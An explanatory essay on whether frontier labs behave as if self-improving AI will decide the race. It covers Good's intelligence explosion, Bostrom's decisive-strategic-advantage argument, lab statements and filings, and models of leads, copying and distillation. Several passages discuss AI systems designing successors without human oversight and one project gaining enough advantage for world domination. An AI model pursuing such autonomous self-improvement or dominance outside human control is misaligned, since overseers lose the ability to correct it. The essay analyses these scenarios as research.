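# Do AI labs act as if self-improving AI will decide the race?

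## What the question is and how it can be tested

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Leaders of these labs say that AI will soon do much of AI research, and some add that the first lab to reach that point may stay ahead. A company that believed this would have reason to spend, hire and sell differently from an ordinary software firm. Outsiders can see a fair amount of what the labs do, so they can check whether the labs act as if they believe it, though this is harder than it looks.

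In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had a roughly 50/50 hunch that what he called a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years. *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described this as the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Patel asked why Anthropic was not building the biggest data centre it could get. Amodei answered that he was surer of the technology than of when the revenue would follow, and that an order sized for the optimistic case would bankrupt the company if the timing slipped by a year. Fortune (2026) contrasted his caution with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that the largest cloud companies were committing. Anthropic's decision to buy less than it could is consistent both with Amodei not fully believing his forecast and with his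 believing it but being careful with money.

Anthropic was buying compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. Training produces a new model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, mostly for paying customers. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides the human work around training between engineers, who write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training, and researchers, who decide which experiments to run and interpret the results.

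### From Good's explosion to Bostrom's decisive advantage

The idea that machines could take over this work is much older than the labs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the standard form of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

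Good's argument leaves out most of what a company would want to know before betting money on it, including how long each round of redesign takes and how much it improves the machine. If every round brought half the improvement of the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first step, so progress would level off instead of exploding. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats these growth rates as an open problem, along with whether an explosion would be local to one project or spread across many. Good also started from a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task, but one that is only very good at AI research might start the cycle of redesign earlier.

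The loop, in which AI systems design and train better successors that then do the same, is now called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic uses the term only for a system that can develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says no such system exists yet. It thinks a looser version is more likely in the near term, in which AI does most of the work while people choose the directions and judge the results. The passage that Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes from the same essay describes the strict version, in which no human takes part. The two versions are easy to confuse, and a lab could expect one without expecting the other.

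How fast the loop runs is a separate question. The takeoff period is the time from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in almost every field, and a faster takeoff means a shorter period. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why this speed affects who wins in a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Katja Grace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 7*. A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technology and other advantages would be enough for complete world domination. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A faster takeoff turns the same head start into a bigger gap in capability.

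As an invented example, suppose one lab crosses the threshold six months before its nearest rival and then works ten times as fast. By the time the rival crosses, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace. If the leader works only 20% faster, it makes a little over seven months of progress in that time, and customers might not notice. The calendar lead is six months in both cases, so anyone who states a lead in months has to specify whose pace they are using.

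Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's post, doubted that any small group would get so far ahead. He argued that a technology is more useful the more widely its owner deploys it, so small groups usually sell or lease what they have, and the rest of the world overtakes them because it is larger. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. By the same arithmetic, a lab with a hundred times that budget would need a hundredfold jump. That is still large, but the objection is much weaker than it was in 2014.

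### Four links in the winner-take-all claim

Writers have used "winner-take-all" for different outcomes. Shulman (2011) described an arms race between states, in which small differences in research progress could produce massive military disparities. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, describe a contest between companies. They argue that AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable labour, so the lab that automates them first is best placed to pull further ahead. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), notes that one developer might monopolise the benefits of AI without the world becoming a "singleton", his word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

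For a company the relevant outcome is the commercial one, and it asks for less than world domination. The first developer to cross some threshold gains a lasting lead and most of the value. That claim is a chain of four links:

1. AI will soon automate AI research.
2. Progress in AI will then speed up greatly.
3. The first lab's lead will grow, or at least last.
4. That lead will capture most of the value.

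The chain is less likely to hold than it sounds when told as a single story. Someone who gives each of its four links a 70 per cent chance, if the links before it hold, should give the whole chain about a 24 per cent chance.

Automation does not necessarily speed up work much, because the tasks left to people limit the overall pace. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole process runs 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly, the process would run only five times as fast, because people would still do the remaining fifth at the old pace. Something similar has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck as its models wrote more of the code.

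A speed-up also does not guarantee a lasting lead. In their February interview, Patel asked Amodei why the top labs keep swapping places every few months if the best coding model makes its owner so productive. Amodei replied that the effect had until recently been too small to see. He estimated that coding models sped up Anthropic's work by 15 to 20 per cent overall, up from perhaps 5 per cent six months earlier, and said that some rivals were using Anthropic's models too. He expects an advantage that is "gradually growing", within what he calls a soft takeoff. This is a reasonable defence, but it also means that there was little evidence yet of a compounding lead.

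A lab might expect a slow takeoff and still think that being first is worth a great deal, so takeoff speed alone does not settle the question. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that one project could gain a decisive lead even if progress is gradual. It disputes the common view that gradual progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many projects trading and stealing each other's methods and none far ahead.

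Amodei disagrees with the last step of the winner-take-all argument because he does not expect a monopoly. He told Patel that network effects produce monopolies such as Facebook's, but that AI looks to him more like cloud computing, where enormous entry costs leave three or perhaps four firms with decent profits. He also expects much of the benefit of curing diseases, for example, to go to the patients. Finally, he suggested that if AI models can build AI models, that ability might spread through the economy until no firm has any special protection. This would undercut the whole argument, because automating research would erode the leader's advantage instead of securing it.

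Amodei therefore accepts the first two links, holds a mild form of the third and rejects the fourth. A lab could consistently reject both the third and the fourth. It would expect research to be automated and progress to become much faster, with rivals copying each advance within months and competition passing most of the gains to customers. It would build quickly to stay in the leading group, but it would not risk the company on being first.

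### What a choice can show

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for what a choice shows about the chooser's beliefs and aims, as opposed to what the chooser says. Looking at choices is appealing when the chooser has a stake in what people think. But every choice depends on beliefs, aims and constraints together, so an observer can't determine all three from the choice alone.

A lab considering a very large order of compute stands to gain *G* if powerful AI arrives on schedule and to lose *L* if it is late. If *p* is the probability that it arrives on schedule, the order is worth placing when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). If bankruptcy would hurt four times as much as success would help, *p* has to exceed 80 per cent, so a lab that puts the chance at 70 per cent declines the order, just as a lab that puts it at 10 does. A founder who thinks it would be a catastrophe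 for a rival to win has a much larger *G*, and might sign at 30 per cent. An observer can infer something about *p* from a refusal only if they know *G* and *L*, and *G* itself depends on whether the lead lasts and what the lab gains from it.

Constraints also make it harder to infer a lab's beliefs from its spending. Amodei pointed out to Patel that compute on the scale Patel was proposing does not exist, so labs' purchases can't show whether they would want that much. A lab may also have little control over its research compute or its profit. In Amodei's account, a lab commits to its total compute a year or two ahead, and customer demand then determines how much is left for research. Anthropic had told investors that it planned to be profitable from 2028, which Patel took as a sign of underinvestment in the year that genius-level AI might arrive. Amodei said that profit mostly appears when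 a lab has guessed demand too low.

This problem is familiar in economics. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, observed that the same choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, and recommended asking people for their probabilities instead of inferring them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, makes the converse point that two decision-makers can accept identical forecasts and still decide differently, because their values, options, constraints and tolerance for risk differ. Yet the report also counts capital investment as a real signal about the future, since investors have something to lose. Both points can be right, but investment is weaker evidence than it sounds of which forecast the investors hold.

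A lab's behaviour can still be evidence, and its strength depends on how much likelier that behaviour is from a lab that believes self-improving AI will decide the race than from one that does not. In Bayesian terms, the observer multiplies their prior odds by this ratio, so a ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged. Heavy spending on data centres is weak evidence, because a company with fast-growing sales and no view about self-improvement would spend heavily too. Keeping the best model for internal use would be stronger evidence, since it gives up revenue, although a lab might also do it for safety reasons or because it lacked the chips to serve customers. Several choices together are stronger evidence than any one of them. For example, a shortage of cash might explain a small order of compute, but it would make lavish spending on side products harder to explain.

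Even if the labs' beliefs were clear, they could still be wrong. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that companies can be visibly racing, and say they are racing, when going fast does not serve even their selfish interests.

### Talk, money and whose belief it is

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by being wrong, and the labs may even gain from their forecasts. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regard the claims as marketing spin, and such predictions help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into the industry. This limits Manski's advice, because a chief executive raising money has much more to gain from shading an answer than a household in a survey does. The statements are still useful evidence. A forecast with odds and a date, such as Amodei's, can embarrass the speaker if it is wrong, unlike a vague claim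 such as "AGI is coming into view".

Spending is better evidence when the spender cannot easily get the money back. A signed contract for future compute is better evidence than a press release about a data centre that the lab may never build, because the lab may owe the contracted money whether or not the revenue arrives. Spending is weaker evidence when the money is someone else's. A founder spending investors' capital keeps a share of the gains but loses much less than the full amount if the bet fails.

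The people who run, staff and fund a lab can have different beliefs and interests. Amodei's hunch about the next three years is his own, and Anthropic's compute order also has to satisfy whoever finances it. Anthropic publishes employees' remarks about how far AI has taken over their work, but notes that these are individual views, not company positions. Investors may believe something else, and someone who holds shares in several labs can do well without any opinion on which lab will win or whether there will be a single winner. Google DeepMind's parent company makes the largest spending decisions and also runs a search engine and a cloud business, so a new data centre may reflect the needs of those businesses more than what the researchers expect.

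## What the labs have said

Anthropic made its boldest claim about a lasting lead in 2023, within weeks of releasing its first model. In a pitch deck obtained by TechCrunch, it told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic was raising money to build a model it hoped would be ten times as capable as the best then available.

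Anthropic wrote "companies" in this line, so it was predicting that a small group, rather than a single winner, would pull away from everyone else. It was asking for the money to join that group. This is a strong version of the third link, that the lead will last, but it applies only to the group as a whole. Anthropic also gave no mechanism here, and the rising cost of training could shut out latecomers whether or not AI ever automates research.

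Those years have arrived, and the evidence is mixed. Meta's difficulties fit the prediction. In March 2026, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reported that Meta, which has vastly more money than Anthropic had in 2023, had delayed its next model after disappointing tests, and that its executives had discussed leasing Google's Gemini in the meantime. But investors are still backing newcomers, so they presumably don't think 2026 is too late to start. According to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million to build a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs", and another, Inherent, raised $50 million to pursue self-improvement.

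### Anthropic since February 2026

Three years after the deck, Amodei expected "three, maybe four" firms to share the market, as in cloud computing. In Patel's interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he reasoned that a newcomer might need $100 billion and the expertise to spend it well, and that its entry would lower the profits that attracted it. He added that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, which should soften competition further.

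Amodei had in mind the Cournot model, in which a few competing firms each choose how much to supply. In its simplest form, with *n* identical firms and a straight-line demand curve, each firm makes 4/(*n* + 1)² of a monopolist's profit, or 25 per cent with three firms and 16 per cent with four. So even in the market he describes, being the only winner would be worth four to six times as much as sharing. He doesn't expect a sole winner, but a gain that large could sway a lab that saw only a modest chance of becoming one.

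Amodei was much surer of the start of the chain, giving a 90 per cent chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years. Most of his remaining technical doubt concerned work whose success is hard to check, such as making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. This doubt matters for the first link because it is harder to check whether a research direction was worth taking than whether a program runs. On the second link, he described the speed-up from AI tools snowballing from 10 per cent to 20, 25 and then 40. For this to continue, Anthropic has to remove whatever still prevents it from "closing the loop", and he called this "one of the biggest priorities within Anthropic".

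Patel objected that hardly any technology spreads as fast as new AI algorithms, which suggests that rivals will share in each advance. Amodei replied that coding was moving fast but that some other parts of AI research were not. The third link depends on whether a lab can keep its discoveries to itself, and his reply about the speed of research leaves that open.

Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because more data and compute do not produce research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this unlikely and included it for completeness. In the second, which Anthropic considers more likely, self-improvement takes its looser form, with people still in charge and the gains compounding. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends on compute and on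 how quickly the systems find more efficient methods.

Anthropic has better evidence that AI can carry out research than that it can choose what to research. In one experiment, it gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of compute. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

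Anthropic tested judgement more directly by finding 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64 per cent. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

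Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the essay, therefore argue for the second link without assuming that Claude will have good judgement. They say most progress in AI comes from incremental work, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If Claude takes over that work, each researcher can direct much more of it, and progress accelerates even if Claude never learns to pick good problems. This argument plausibly supports some acceleration, but people would still choose the problems, and by Amdahl's law that would limit how much progress speeds up.

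On the third link, Favaro and Clark warn in the essay that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". This claim is about pausing, and it assumes that rivals are close behind. If the front-runner already had a large and fast-growing lead, a short pause would not let a rival take the lead. Favaro and Clark do not claim that the first lab would capture most of the value, and they admit they have no good intuitions about an economy in which AI improves itself quickly.

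Anthropic's staff and the press have sometimes stated the first link more strongly. Transformer quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger as saying that self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is already "a present phenomenon". Axios summarised Clark as arguing that self-improvement is the likely next step, whereas the essay calls full self-improvement "not inevitable".

### The prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed a Form S-1, the registration statement a company gives the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the filing as making "closing the loop" Anthropic's core business plan and as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

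That statement to investors falls short of a winner-take-all claim. It makes self-improvement a condition for staying in the race, while the third link requires self-improvement to be enough for staying ahead. An airline in 1960 could have correctly said that it would lose to its rivals without jets, but jets gave no airline a lasting lead because the others bought them too. Companies also routinely warn investors that they will suffer if they fall behind on technology.

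Anthropic's description of its long-term goal also suggests a focus on customers. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic's filing describes this goal as a "country of geniuses in a data center". Anthropic wants to give Claude increasingly open-ended assignments and eventually run millions of copies at once. Patel suggested in February that a lab could use such a workforce for AI research or have it start companies of its own. In the plan Franzen describes, the copies would work for other organisations, which is how a company would make money in a market with several suppliers.

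In the amendments that followed, Anthropic made a firmer claim about the second link. Its safety policy contains a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that, in the first amendment, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, the company said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two judgements are consistent because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns where the research is heading, which makes the later one partly a forecast.

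Doubling the pace of work would matter for the race but would not decide it. If one lab worked at twice the old pace and its rival did not, a six-month head start would grow to a year of progress at the old pace by the time the rival adopted the method. A year is a serious lead in this industry, though perhaps not a lasting one.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 translated longer passages of the first amendment in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). In them, Anthropic admits that it has previously failed to notice in time that its own research had sped up a lot, and that it might do so again. It also says that it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own, without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible, and that it is considering a change to its safety policy to keep people in charge. This is in tension with the slogan "closing the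 loop", which in the June essay meant a future in which Claude would continuously improve later versions of Claude. The plan in the prospectus looks closer to the essay's middle scenario, in which AI does most of the work and people still direct it.

Statements in a prospectus deserve more weight than statements on a podcast because investors can sue over them more easily. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or was misleading because it left out a fact. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. An investor who sued over a misleading interview under the general anti-fraud rule would have to prove that the speaker knew the truth or was reckless about it. Section 11 can also make directors and the banks selling the shares liable, unless they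 show that they checked the registration statement with reasonable care.

Forecasts and opinions get more protection, since nobody can guarantee the future. But the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a company can be liable for stating an opinion in a registration statement that it does not sincerely hold. The special protection that Congress gave companies' forecasts in 1995 also does not cover initial public offerings. An S-1 is therefore unusually useful evidence of what a lab believes. If Anthropic's leaders privately doubted that AI would speed up their research, telling investors the opposite in an S-1 would expose the company to lawsuits.

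Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has limits as evidence. Its cover warns that the information is incomplete and may change, and Section 11 applies to the version that takes effect. Lawyers also include every risk they can, because omitting one can bring a lawsuit, while warning of one that never materialises does little harm. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the warnings include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Among so many warnings, a sentence saying that Anthropic "may imminently" cross a threshold is weak evidence. The later statement that it had made a determination is stronger, because it reports a conclusion the company has reached.

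Investors who dislike the plan will have little power to change it. A company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most questions put to shareholders, although a separate trust will elect a majority of the board.

### OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that "we may totally fail at this goal". As of March 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still giving the same dates. Transformer quotes him describing the interns as systems that "can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" and the 2028 system as "fully automated".

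September 2026 has passed, but it is hard to judge whether OpenAI met the first target because "intern" is vague. Under a loose definition, any tool that noticeably speeds up researchers would count. Amodei estimated in February that coding models were already doing this at Anthropic, and OpenAI had similar tools. A stricter definition would require the system to take on a research problem and return with a usable result. In March, OpenAI's best model could solve only 8 per cent of the tasks in a test built from research and engineering bottlenecks the company had run into. The 2028 target is a better test of the lab's beliefs because "fully automated" is harder to interpret loosely.

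OpenAI has also said that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, helped to build itself. This is self-improvement only in the loose sense, because people still run the project. Altman drew the same distinction in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he called using AI to speed up AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He wrote that progress would obviously be very different if researchers could do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", but he did not say that they would.

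Altman's most extreme remark about the value of winning is much older. TechCrunch reported that he told an audience in 2019 that OpenAI might "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything that anyone could ever reach. He was explaining that the company had capped its investors' returns because no single group of investors should own so much. The remark expresses the fourth link in its strongest form, although he offered it as a possibility. It is weak evidence of what OpenAI believes now, because Altman said it before the company had a commercial product or a close rival, and OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

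OpenAI does not treat the subject as a secret. In May 2026 it sponsored a conference on recursive self-improvement in San Francisco that drew researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Information. A lab that thought the race depended on a few ideas about self-improvement might hesitate to bring its rivals together to discuss them. But researchers can discuss a field without revealing anything important, and such events are good for recruiting.

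### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has been more cautious. In May 2025 it announced that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on its Gemini models, had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. This is a case of AI improving AI, but a lab would need about 70 discoveries of that size to halve its training time.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop could close without a human in it. But in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November that year, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress.

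Both statements could be true. If further gains are getting harder to find, AI's help could be a large part of what keeps progress on its usual trend. That would support the first link but give little support to the second. Or Kavukcuoglu may simply have been more enthusiastic than the lab's own report. Neither statement is about rivals, so neither bears on whether the first lab to automate research would keep its lead.

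### Meta, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable". Two months later he came closer to stating the third link, when he said on a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the greater risk was to build too slowly and be "out of position" when superintelligence arrived. Being out of position is worse than being a few months late, so his remark implies that a lead would last for some time. It doesn't imply a single winner, because a company that expected four winners and feared being fifth would give the same reason for spending.

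Elon Musk's remarks about xAI, by contrast, suggest that he doesn't expect self-improving AI to decide the race. Transformer reports that in March 2026, after most of the company's co-founders had left, he said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Rebuilding would make little sense if the leaders were about to become impossible to catch. But he could hardly have told his staff and investors that it was too late, whatever he believed.

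The clearest doubts come from Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a lab that set out to build superintelligence without selling other products first. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that when one company makes an advance, others scramble to produce something similar and competition pushes prices down. He expected many companies to specialise in different niches. He therefore rejects the fourth link and casts doubt on the third. Sutskever has an interest in the answer, since his company started years after OpenAI and needs the race to stay open.

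### Interviews with 25 researchers

Chief executives do most of the public talking, but Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The participants came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding and mathematics and gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would happen next, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the labs. The count of 20 measures concern more than expectation, because someone can think a risk severe and urgent while giving it only a 10 per cent chance.

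Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. This finding is the closest to the third link, because giving up sales makes more sense if a model is worth more for research than as a product. Fear of misuse or theft could also explain keeping these systems internal.

The sample is small and Field, Douglas and Krueger did not draw it at random, so these counts are not a reliable measure of opinion across whole labs. People who accept an interview about intelligence explosions may also take the idea more seriously than their colleagues. The interviews predate the coding agents of 2026, and the same people might well expect faster progress today. Still, a researcher talking to other researchers has less reason to exaggerate than a chief executive who is raising money, even if many lab employees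 own shares.

### The claims compared

The labs talk much more about automating research and speeding up progress than about lasting leads or capturing the value. They may doubt that a lead would last or that they would capture the value, and Amodei and Sutskever have given reasons for doubt. They may also have good reason to keep quiet. Amodei told Patel that his lawyers never want him to say the word "monopoly". A lab that publicly predicted it would capture most of the value of AI would invite antitrust cases and alarm its customers, while a prediction of faster progress mostly pleases investors. The labs' silence is therefore weaker evidence of disbelief than it seems. So is an outright denial, because lawyers would recommend one whatever the lab believed.

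The table grades each lab's statements. A dash means that the statements described here do not address the link.

| Lab | AI will soon automate AI research | Progress will then speed up greatly | The first lab's lead will last | The lead will capture most of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asserted, with people still directing the work | Asserted; expects the pace to double | Asserted for a leading group in 2023; "gradually growing" advantage in 2026 | Denied; Amodei expects three or four firms |
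| OpenAI | Asserted, with a target of March 2028 | Asserted conditionally | — | Raised as a possibility in 2019 |
| Google DeepMind | Partly asserted; full automation left open | Mixed | — | — |
| Meta | Early signs asserted | "Slow for now" | Implied, in a mild form | — |
| xAI | — | — | Doubted by implication | — |
| Safe Superintelligence | — | — | Doubted | Denied |

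## When self-improving AI would leave one winner

The first lab to start the self-improvement loop can pull away from the others, but this depends on whether rivals can copy it, whether the gains keep coming and how much compute each lab has. People usually argue that the first lab will pull away, but the labs seldom explain why the first to automate research should stay ahead.

### How a six-month lead grows

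In the earlier example, one lab automates research six months before its nearest rival and then works ten times as fast. By the time the rival automates research too, the first lab leads by 60 months of progress at the old rate.

The rival now works ten times as fast too, so the lead stays at 60 months. On the calendar the rival is still only six months behind, because it reaches each level of capability six months after the leader did. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, the gap in capability widens, but the delay stays the same for any two labs that follow the same path without affecting each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, calls these two measures the capability gap and the calendar lag, and distinguishes both from the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

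A six-month lead can still decide a race if the leader uses it to do something the rival cannot undo, such as buying up the chips the rival would need.

The 60-month figure also depends on assumptions that may be wrong. The table shows the lead that results from changing each assumption separately, measured in months of progress at the old rate.

| Change to the example | Lead when the rival crosses the threshold | What happens next |
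|---|---|---|
| None | 60 months | Stays at 60 |
| The rival copies each advance after three months | 30 months | Stays at 30 |
| Each lab's tenfold speed halves every three months | 32 months | Falls to 8 after six more months, then to 2 after another six |
| Compute limits both labs to twice the old speed | 12 months | Stays at 12 if both have the same compute |

### Copying and the fast follower

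A rival that copies every advance after three months also gets the automated researcher after three months. By then the leader is 30 months ahead, and the lead stays at 30 months because it equals the copying delay multiplied by the speed of research. That is half of 60 months, but five times the six-month lead the leader started with. To keep the lead at six months, the rival would have to copy each advance within about 18 days. Copying therefore keeps the lead small only if it speeds up along with research, which it might, since a follower can use AI to copy too.

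In Gan's model, a follower does its own research and also closes about 11 per cent of the gap each month by copying the leader, so it gains more from copying when the leader is further ahead. At the start, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from copying. Copying helps less as the gap narrows, and a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to draw level with a leader that has stopped advancing. Gan fitted the model to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but are not measurements of it.

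Parker Whitfill, an economist at the AI evaluation group METR, has argued that a rival may be able to overtake the leader without copying its methods. Suppose a lab uses Model A to build Model B and Model B to build Model C, then sells access to Model C. A fast follower, meaning a lab that stays close behind the leader at lower cost, can rent Model C and use it to build Model D. The follower is now ahead without having paid to develop B or C.

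The argument is good, but it makes the follower's job sound easier than it is. Renting Model C gives the follower a researcher as good as the leader's, but not the leader's data, unpublished methods or trained model. The follower still has to reproduce much of that before it can build anything better.

The usual reply to Whitfill is that the leader will keep its best models internal and sell weaker or narrower ones. It could also cap outsiders' usage, which would matter if AI systems that do research need a lot of compute to run. Holding back a model works like a copying delay. If progress is ten times as fast as before, a lab that waits three months before each release lets rivals rent only models that are 30 months out of date at the old pace. But the leader gives up sales while it waits, and a competitor with a slightly worse model can take those customers.

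Selling access also exposes a model to distillation, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This spares it much of the work of finding out how to get good answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

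Anthropic has a commercial interest in this complaint, but others have reached similar conclusions. The NSA, CISA and FBI found in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that distillation significantly shortens followers' development time and cuts their costs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). ByteDance is an exception that supports the same conclusion. Its founder reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan's *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (2026).

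However, a follower that distils the leader's model by imitating its answers gets closer to the leader without necessarily learning how to pass it. A follower also cannot distil a model it cannot query.

Leaks and staff movement can spread the methods behind even an unreleased model. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists espionage and returning staff among the ways Chinese labs gain from American ones, alongside distillation, smuggled chips and the use of American models as research tools. Researchers who change employers know what worked and what failed at their old lab, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Automating research might reduce what spreads through staff, because fewer people would understand how the newest models were made. It would also make theft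 more damaging, because anyone who stole such a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the automated researcher itself and would need only the compute to run it.

Some evidence suggests that labs catch up with each other. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) examined 12 developers and found that they improved most in the categories where they lagged the frontier, even after controlling for how strong their models were overall. This pattern could come from copying or from developers working on their own weak spots. Some of it may also be chance, since a developer with an unluckily low score will tend to do better next time. Public leaderboards also don't show any lead that a lab keeps private.

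Copying between labs could even make progress accelerate. Suppose each improvement at a lab leads to 0.6 further improvements there, so that improvements at a lab working alone would soon dwindle. If each one also leads to 0.3 further improvements at each of two rivals, the total is 1.2, and the three labs accelerate together. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this possibility with illustrative values and contrasts it with closed labs that each have a strong self-improvement loop. If the model with copying is closer to the truth, AI research could speed up greatly without leaving any lab far ahead.

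### Whether the gains keep coming

In the example with diminishing returns, the leader never gets more than about 43 months past the threshold, and the rival soon approaches the same plateau. The lead is large for a few months and then mostly disappears.

Economists ask how much AI's efficiency rises when the total research effort so far doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, progress accelerates, because each round of research yields more than enough extra AI labour to carry out the next. If it less than doubles, progress slows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency rises about 2.1-fold, just above the twofold threshold. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 1.4-fold to 5.7-fold, so the data are compatible with either outcome.

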